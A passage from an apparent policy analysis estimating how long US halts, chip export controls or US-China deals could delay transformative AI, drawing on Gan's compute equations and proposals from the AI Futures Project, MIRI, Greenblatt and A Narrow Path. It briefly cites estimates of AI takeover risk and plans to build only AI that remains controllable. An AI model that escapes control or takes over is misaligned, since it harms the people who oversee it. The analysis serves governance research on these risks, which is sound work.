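The bottom row is a limit that no coalition could reach, because China already makes chips and would continue to. The 24-month row is close to the estimate for 2027 and 2028, but it would apply to the whole period only if China could not expand its factories after that. If a halt began in 2028, the fastest follower in that row would reach TED-AI around the end of 2031, and Chinese HBM could be plentiful by then. The 12-month row is a fairer average for a coalition that denies China chips and memory but can't stop its factories from growing. Combining that row with the two more realistic speeds gives the 20 to 30 months stated at the start.

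The start date of the controls affects the delay about as much as their strictness. Suppose the coalition halves the growth rate of Chinese compute two years before the halt. Chinese compute then grows fourfold instead of 16-fold over those two years, which halves China's research speed on the day of the halt. For the follower at 0.53, the delay rises from 20 months to 36, even if the American lead has not grown.

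Late controls would shorten the delay. If China saw the embargo coming and bought enough chips to keep its compute growing normally for the first year of the halt, the same follower would be delayed by only 13 months. A government that wanted a long delay should therefore restrict chips before announcing the halt.

### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic thinks tighter controls might lock in a US lead of 12 to 24 months over China, but this is a target for staying ahead, not for a halt. The company proposes action against distillation and tighter limits on DUV machines and their servicing. It also cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector.

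Each extra month of lead adds much less than a month to the delay. If the follower at 0.53 started 12 months behind instead of six, a permanent halt would delay TED-AI by 11 months instead of ten. If it started 24 months behind, the delay would be 13 months. These figures assume that China learns nothing from American work while it catches up, and the delays would be shorter if it did. The extra lead adds so little because, in this model, Chinese compute keeps doubling every six months and the extra ground is small compared with the distance to TED-AI.

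The advantage in compute matters more. If the ratio of 11 to one also held between the leading developers, China would progress at 30% of the American pace, and the delay would be 20 to 21 months. The United States could halt for 17 to 22 months before China caught up. So Anthropic's figure is a reasonable target for a government that wants a temporary halt without losing its lead.

### Algorithms and smuggling

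Better algorithms could make up for missing chips faster than Gan's equations allow. In the 12-month row, compute doubles once a year instead of twice. If better algorithms also doubled the useful work of each chip every year, beyond the progress already in the model, growth would return to its normal rate and the embargo would cause no delay.

Savings of that size are possible for a time, as the 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 suggests. The main uncertainty is whether researchers could keep finding them with few chips. Anthropic argues that discovering better algorithms takes a lot of compute, because each idea needs experiments. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, one commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another expected someone to find and publish a far more efficient learning method that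 runs on modest hardware. One such discovery would make every estimate in the table too long.

An embargo would also give Chinese developers more reason to get Chinese chips working. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Without access to Nvidia chips, it would have to keep trying. Epoch AI thinks such work could improve Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's, and so get more performance from each chip.

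Critics of export controls say that they speed up China's drive for chip independence. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing identified its dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than a decade ago and would pursue self-sufficiency with or without the controls. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 this year supports this view. The drive might still accelerate if China also lost access to Dutch and Japanese tools, but Beijing has already committed much of the money, including a $47.5 billion state fund for the chip industry.

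Smuggling could undo more of the embargo than comparisons with Nvidia suggest. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it. This would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. Huawei's output would rise from just under a million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11% of Nvidia's. That is a small share in a commercial contest, but during a halt, Huawei's output would be nearly twice as much compute as China would otherwise own at the end of that year. Even a tenth of that smuggling would double Huawei's production.

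A halt would also increase the incentive to smuggle. It would reduce American demand for training chips, leaving memory makers and Nvidia's foreign distributors with more unsold stock and fewer legal customers. South Korea and Taiwan would have to police their own companies while those companies were losing money.

### Retaliation and the price for each member

China could retaliate by restricting raw materials. Rhodium Group finds that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. China controls about 79% of germanium production, which is needed for optical fibre, and it restricted exports of germanium and gallium in 2023 in response to American chip controls. Chip equipment makers also depend on Chinese tungsten, molybdenum and rare-earth magnets. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences even for foreign products containing as little as 0.1%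 of certain Chinese rare earths, but it postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce.

The International Energy Agency estimates that new rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open, so the coalition could not replace Chinese supplies during a halt of two or three years.

A halt would weaken some of these threats. Countries that had stopped frontier development would need less optical fibre for new data centres, and a shortage of chip equipment would slow AI everywhere, which is what the coalition wants. But magnets are also used in cars, industrial robots and phones. Germany or Japan might have to choose between its car industry and a policy meant to delay a technology in which neither leads.

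The members would also give up sales. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) points out that current controls require the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments to let their companies lose Chinese customers, and that American tariffs had made allies less willing to act together. The Pax Silica agreement is the closest thing to such a coalition today. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), calls it overdue but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between American and Chinese technology, because many governments already worry about depending on the United States.

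Allied governments have so far had to restrict their companies while American ones advanced quickly with the best chips. If an American halt meant that American companies lost the most, a Dutch or Korean government could more easily defend restrictions on its own companies. It might also insist on a say in when the halt ended.

The halt depends on some members of the coalition more than others. If South Korea resumed HBM sales, Chinese output could rise within months, because SMIC has spare logic dies. If Japan let its toolmakers service Chinese machines again, the effect on total compute would probably take more than a year to appear, and the halt might be over by then.

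### Plan B and the longest estimates

The AI Futures Project has considered a coalition against China that would seek a lead in AI rather than a halt. Marsh explains this "Plan B" in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog. Without a strong international agreement, the United States would build a lead of at least a year and develop the most capable AI it could still control. It would then use up the lead on automated safety research. Meanwhile, it would sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, including Chinese ones. In the group's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, Plan B is an American-led campaign of cyberattacks and eventually physical strikes on data centres and chip factories. By 2031, the president must choose between handing power to superhuman AI and going to war.

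Under Plan B, American companies would keep advancing until their lead was long enough, so TED-AI would be delayed worldwide only by the part of that lead the United States then used to slow down. A chip embargo combined with a halt would probably gain more time with less violence, but it would share some of Plan B's dangers. Marsh warns that China might escalate if it believed the United States was aiming for permanent dominance, and that years of hostile chip production would make a later deal harder to verify. A halt would give China less reason to fear permanent American dominance, but the Chinese government might not believe the halt was real. Taiwan, which holds the most valuable choke point, is also the member most exposed to Chinese military pressure.

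Marsh expects a deal with China to carry far less risk than Plan B, and says that people within the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls are good at all. Export controls worsen China's prospects in a race, which gives China more reason to negotiate but may give the United States less. If the United States had already halted, the controls should reduce its interest in a deal by less, because it would not be trying to win.

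One commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves cause a much longer delay, of 15 to 30 years "in many worlds".

Of the results above, only the 20 years for Gan's weak follower with no new chips falls within that range. But the commenter had in mind a variant of the group's cooperative plan, in which China also accepts the limits, so the guess isn't evidence about a coalition that leaves China out.

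*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes broader controls. It would also use the concentrated chip supply chain, in this case to track every new AI chip. Inspectors would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and governments would restrict research on better algorithms, which could otherwise keep improving AI on the remaining chips. A coalition without China could not monitor clusters or restrict research in China, where about 1.8 million H100-equivalents are already running.

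## The smallest coalition for a given delay

The United States could probably delay TED-AI by about a year on its own. For a delay of five years, China would have to halt as well, and the two countries would need to control the chips everyone else buys. For a delay of twenty years, almost every country would have to take part, and governments would have to restrict research as well as chips.

These answers depend on the strongest developer outside each coalition, because the delay ends when the first outsider reaches the milestone. If Britain and the whole European Union joined an American halt, they would add almost no delay, whereas China could add years.

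### How strong an outsider can be

Gan's equations can give the most compute an outsider could have without cutting short a delay of a given length. Suppose the halt begins the day the Automated Coder arrives and the outsider is then 12 months behind, like the European company in the earlier example. Suppose also that the outsider learns nothing more from the halted developers and gets no more chips.

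1. The outsider has to cover what American companies did in the 12 months before the halt and would have done in the 18 months after it. At the research capacity OpenAI has on the day of the halt, that takes (12/ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 2^(−12/12)) = 40.3 months.
2. With a fraction c of OpenAI's compute, the outsider works at √c of that capacity, so it needs 40.3/√c months.
3. Without a halt TED-AI would arrive at month 18. A delay of D months therefore requires 40.3/√c to be at least D + 18.

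The table converts these fractions into H100-equivalents, using OpenAI's 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The last column shows how much compute the outsider could start with if that compute doubled every six months instead of staying the same.

| Delay | Limit if the outsider gets no new chips | Limit if its compute keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.1 million | 435,000 |
| 5 years | 465,000 | 1,200 |
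| 20 years | 42,000 | Less than one chip |

A coalition seeking a one-year delay could leave out almost every country except China. Other countries host about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, but a single developer would have to gather an eighth of them, and keep doubling its stock, to end the delay within the year.

A five-year delay is much harder to achieve, because a developer that kept buying chips could start with almost none and still reach TED-AI less than five years late. The last column exaggerates this danger, since its growth rate would take a company from 1,200 H100-equivalents to about ten million in six and a half years. But a long delay clearly depends on who gets new chips. An outsider with 200,000 H100-equivalents would reach TED-AI more than eight years late if it could buy no more, but only about a year and a half late if its compute kept doubling.

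A halt that left out China would delay TED-AI by less than five years, even if China got no new chips. By Parrack's ratio, China's leading company has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and it starts six months behind rather than twelve. By the earlier calculation, it would reach TED-AI 50 months late if its compute never grew. A merged national project with 1.2 million H100-equivalents would be only about 26 months late. Both delays would be shorter in practice because China makes its own chips.

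The United States alone narrowly passes the one-year test. Its halt would cause an estimated delay of 10 to 20 months, but only about four if China merged its laboratories and raced. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of a year's delay would also need the chip suppliers in its coalition.

### What the main proposals promise

Published proposals contain longer and rounder figures, most of which are targets or planning assumptions.

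In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation would give ten years for safety work and a slow approach to powerful AI. Action by the US government would give one to three years, and a leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% with strong cooperation to 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort.

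Each period is the time that a given level of political will might provide. Greenblatt doesn't count on the longest one, and favours working mainly on the plans that need only a company or a small team inside it. The one to three years for the US government are close to the delays calculated for the United States with and without the chip suppliers.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. It forecasts superintelligence in 2030 without the deal, and 2040 is its target with the deal. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he hoped to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

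The deal would slow development for the first half of those ten years and halt it for the second half. In Gan's summary of the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Without the deal, AI would have passed the top experts by 2030 at the latest. The deal therefore delays that milestone, which is close to TED-AI, by at least five years, and the ten-year delay applies only to superintelligence.

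Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a halt for as long as necessary, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Keeping the council small would make the rules easier to change. Their plan would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

They propose such a long halt because nobody knows how hard it will be to align superintelligence. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Governments could lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had solved related problems for years, but might first also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power.

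The decades-long delay is a target, but the same paper also forecasts how long other developers would take to catch up with today's frontier. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. According to the paper, it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

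A Narrow Path, another plan to prevent extinction from AI, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass laws and set up institutions to stop dangerous development at home. They would then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states and to stop rogue developers. A Narrow Path gives 20 years as the delay the plan should achieve if carried out correctly, so this figure is also a target.

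### Whether chip suppliers could replace China

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement against superintelligence can work without every country joining. It says a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter developers elsewhere. The argument is persuasive for countries that have few chips and can't make more. Most of them start far below the five-year limit of 465,000 H100-equivalents, and a coalition could keep them there.

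This argument is much less persuasive for China, which has a large stock of chips and factories that can make more. Even if the suppliers also stopped servicing those factories, the delay would be less than four years by the earlier estimate. A coalition could include the suppliers instead of China if it wanted a delay of two years, or perhaps three, but not five.

A deal between the United States and China would still need the suppliers' help. If Taiwan and South Korea sold chips freely to everyone else, a European company could reach TED-AI about 17 months late by the earlier estimate, and the deal would delay progress little more than an American halt alone. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement without global enforcement to gain a couple of years, which also suggests that the two countries could not achieve a long delay by restraining only themselves.

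The suppliers might not have to sign anything for the first few years, because the United States could bind many of them through its export law, as it does now. It could also forbid American cloud companies to train frontier models in their foreign data centres. China would have to stop exporting its own AI chips. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology, and criticises the scenario for treating such countries as a side issue and assuming that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy".

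The smallest plausible coalition for a five-year delay is therefore the United States and China, with the chip suppliers either as members or under effective American control.

### A US halt as the first step

Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could halt first, without waiting for China or any other country to agree, and then use its lead to negotiate a wider halt. Stopping first would be a large sacrifice, which might convince other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. They don't think a halt by one country would be stable for long, and if the American lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time.

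The lead would leave some time for talks, but not much. China would probably catch up after seven to nine months. Assuming Parrack's compute ratio, the United States could halt for almost 20 months and still reach TED-AI first, though it would be behind China for the second half of that period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force.

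A full treaty would therefore come too late, but a rough interim deal might not. The two governments could agree to stop the largest training runs and check on each other with satellites, inspectors and trade records. They could develop better verification methods while the deal was in force.

China's participation also matters less in the first year than later. Gan estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe under several kinds of pause, in which safety research continues and the chips that had been improving capabilities join it:

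| Who pauses, and for how long | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% |
| The United States, 12 months | 29% |
| Both countries, 12 months | 27% |
| Both countries, 24 months | 7% |
| Both countries, 36 months | 2.3% |

In this model, almost all the benefit of the first 12 months comes from the American halt. China's agreement matters because it lets the pause continue. The figures use the same 75% risk at full speed as before, and assume that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both countries instead continue until each has TED-AI, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% risk.

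By halting first, the United States would give up its main concession before the talks began. It could keep some bargaining power by setting a date on which its companies would resume unless China had joined. If the talks failed and American companies resumed after a year, the halt would still have delayed TED-AI by about five months on Gan's assumptions, but the American lead would be gone. The two countries would then race from nearly the same point, with less room for caution than before.

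### Why a two-country pause weakens with time

A joint pause keeps the capability gap between the United States and China fixed, but if both countries keep adding chips, the time China would need to close it in secret shrinks, because a project that starts later has more compute to begin with. In Gan's example, a secret Chinese project launched on the first day of the pause would match the frozen American frontier in 12 months. One launched after a year would need 8.6 months, and one launched after two years would need 5.7.

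The United States has to discover the project and resume its own development before that time runs out. Gan asks how much monitoring would deter China from cheating, and whether both countries would pay for it. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances while its rival stays paused gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6.

1. Compared with an open race, complying is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and cheating without a response is worth 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of escaping discovery in time is 1.5/2.2, or 68%, at most.
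2. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, it escapes for w months with probability e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556.
4. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months. The time China needs falls below that at month 18.9.

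After month 18.9, enough monitoring could still deter China, but it would cost each country more than the agreement was worth. The date is only an illustration, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence about their real values. Different choices move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
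| The United States needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| China's own research runs at 0.42 of the American pace | 2.5 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. They will then pay for more monitoring and be less tempted to cheat.

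The last row is the most worrying because Parrack's ratio puts China's pace higher still, at 0.53 of the American pace. On the first day of a pause, China would need only about seven months to catch up. That is barely above the 6.9-month minimum under Gan's figure for the burden of monitoring, so cooperation would stop being worthwhile almost as soon as it began. If that burden were halved, the minimum would fall to about 3.4 months, and a pause with China at this pace could last into its second year.

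Deterrence at this level is also quite weak. Inspectors would catch only about a third of secret projects in time. Given these payoffs, that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but not enough to reassure a government that fears even one project succeeding.

A secret project that overtook the frozen frontier might still lose the race to TED-AI, as China does in Gan's example of a 36-month pause. The monitoring calculation assumes even a temporary lead would be valuable, because a country could use it before anyone reached TED-AI. If only reaching TED-AI first mattered, a follower in that position would have little reason to cheat.

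More chips would also shorten the delay that a pause achieves. To delay TED-AI by five years, the two countries would have to pause for nearly six and a half years, since 12 × log₂(2^(78/12) − 1.828) = 77.6 months. They would then go from the Automated Coder to TED-AI in less than two weeks. Compute could hardly double 13 times during the pause, but even much slower growth would leave a dangerous stockpile of chips.

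A long deal therefore has to limit or control new chips. In an interview published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes that each country hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, so that if the deal broke down, each could destroy the chips the other had added since it began. Secret projects would then gain much less from waiting. But Friedman warns that data centres built to be easy to destroy could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm.

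### How long a deal might last

*AI 2040* proposes a deal that its authors give a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman. If the yearly risk is constant, it is about 6%, and the chance that the deal stays intact is 72% after five years, 52% after ten and 27% after twenty. Friedman also reports that they give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening at all. Together these estimates imply a 2% to 8% chance that the deal begins and then works for ten years, although governments might make some other deal.

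Friedman thinks the main difficulty is the balance of power. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, and the American government would probably reject a deal that gave China both. Better inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't make the terms acceptable. Friedman would start with narrower agreements, such as limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

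Monitoring would also have to be nearly complete. According to Friedman, the scenario relies on declaring and refitting about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, using many systems that don't exist yet. At the 2026 total, the remaining 1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer held all of it, that would be within the limit for a five-year delay but almost five times the limit for a twenty-year delay.

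Members of the AI Futures Project are less worried about secret projects. In an online discussion, one of them expected such a project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, and put its chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. By Gan's equations, a project that started at the Automated Coder with a thirtieth of OpenAI's compute and no new chips would need more than 14 years to reach TED-AI, which supports some optimism.

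That calculation leaves out new algorithms that need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls to a third every year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years. After eight years it would take 16, few enough to fit within the MIRI agreement's size limit for unmonitored clusters. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, which alone was worth about two years of the usual improvement.

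This is why the MIRI agreement would restrict research as well as compute. The proposal argues that monitoring is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The AI Futures Project also wants to slow algorithmic progress, but would make research public instead of restricting what scientists can tell each other. One critic replied that publication has driven most past advances and that governments should limit it. A member of the project was open to stricter rules but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

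A twenty-year delay would require members to keep all of this going through several changes of government and to act against any country that refused. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft says the agreement allows sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The agreement also gives members an orderly way to withdraw, so it could end early even if nobody broke it.

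The table lists the estimates. A forecast predicts what a coalition would achieve, a calculation follows from Gan's equations, and a target is the delay a proposal is meant to achieve.

| Coalition | Delay | Source | Kind of figure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 6 months until China catches up | Scher and colleagues | Forecast | Catching up takes about as long as the present lead |
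| United States | 10 to 20 months | Gan's equations, Parrack's compute ratios | Calculation | Chinese companies continue at their present pace |
| United States, by government action | 1 to 3 years | Greenblatt | Planning assumption | The government secures a lead and spends it on safety |
| United States, United Kingdom and EU | 10 to 20 months | Gan's equations | Calculation | American law would stop Google DeepMind anyway |
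| United States and the chip suppliers | 20 to 30 months | Gan's equations | Calculation | Chinese compute doubles only once a year |
| United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years until the next developer catches up | Scher and colleagues | Forecast | Developers in other countries carry on |
| United States and China, with control of new chips | 5 to 8 years | Gan's equations | Calculation | The strongest outsider has 200,000 to 465,000 H100-equivalents and gets no more |
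| United States and China, then other major powers | 10 years for superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Target | The deal holds until 2040 |
| Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Greenblatt | Planning assumption | Governments have the political will |
| Worldwide | 20 years | A Narrow Path | Target | Countries carry out every measure correctly |
| Nearly every country, led by the United States and China | Potentially decades | Scher and colleagues | Target | Monitoring covers both chips and research |
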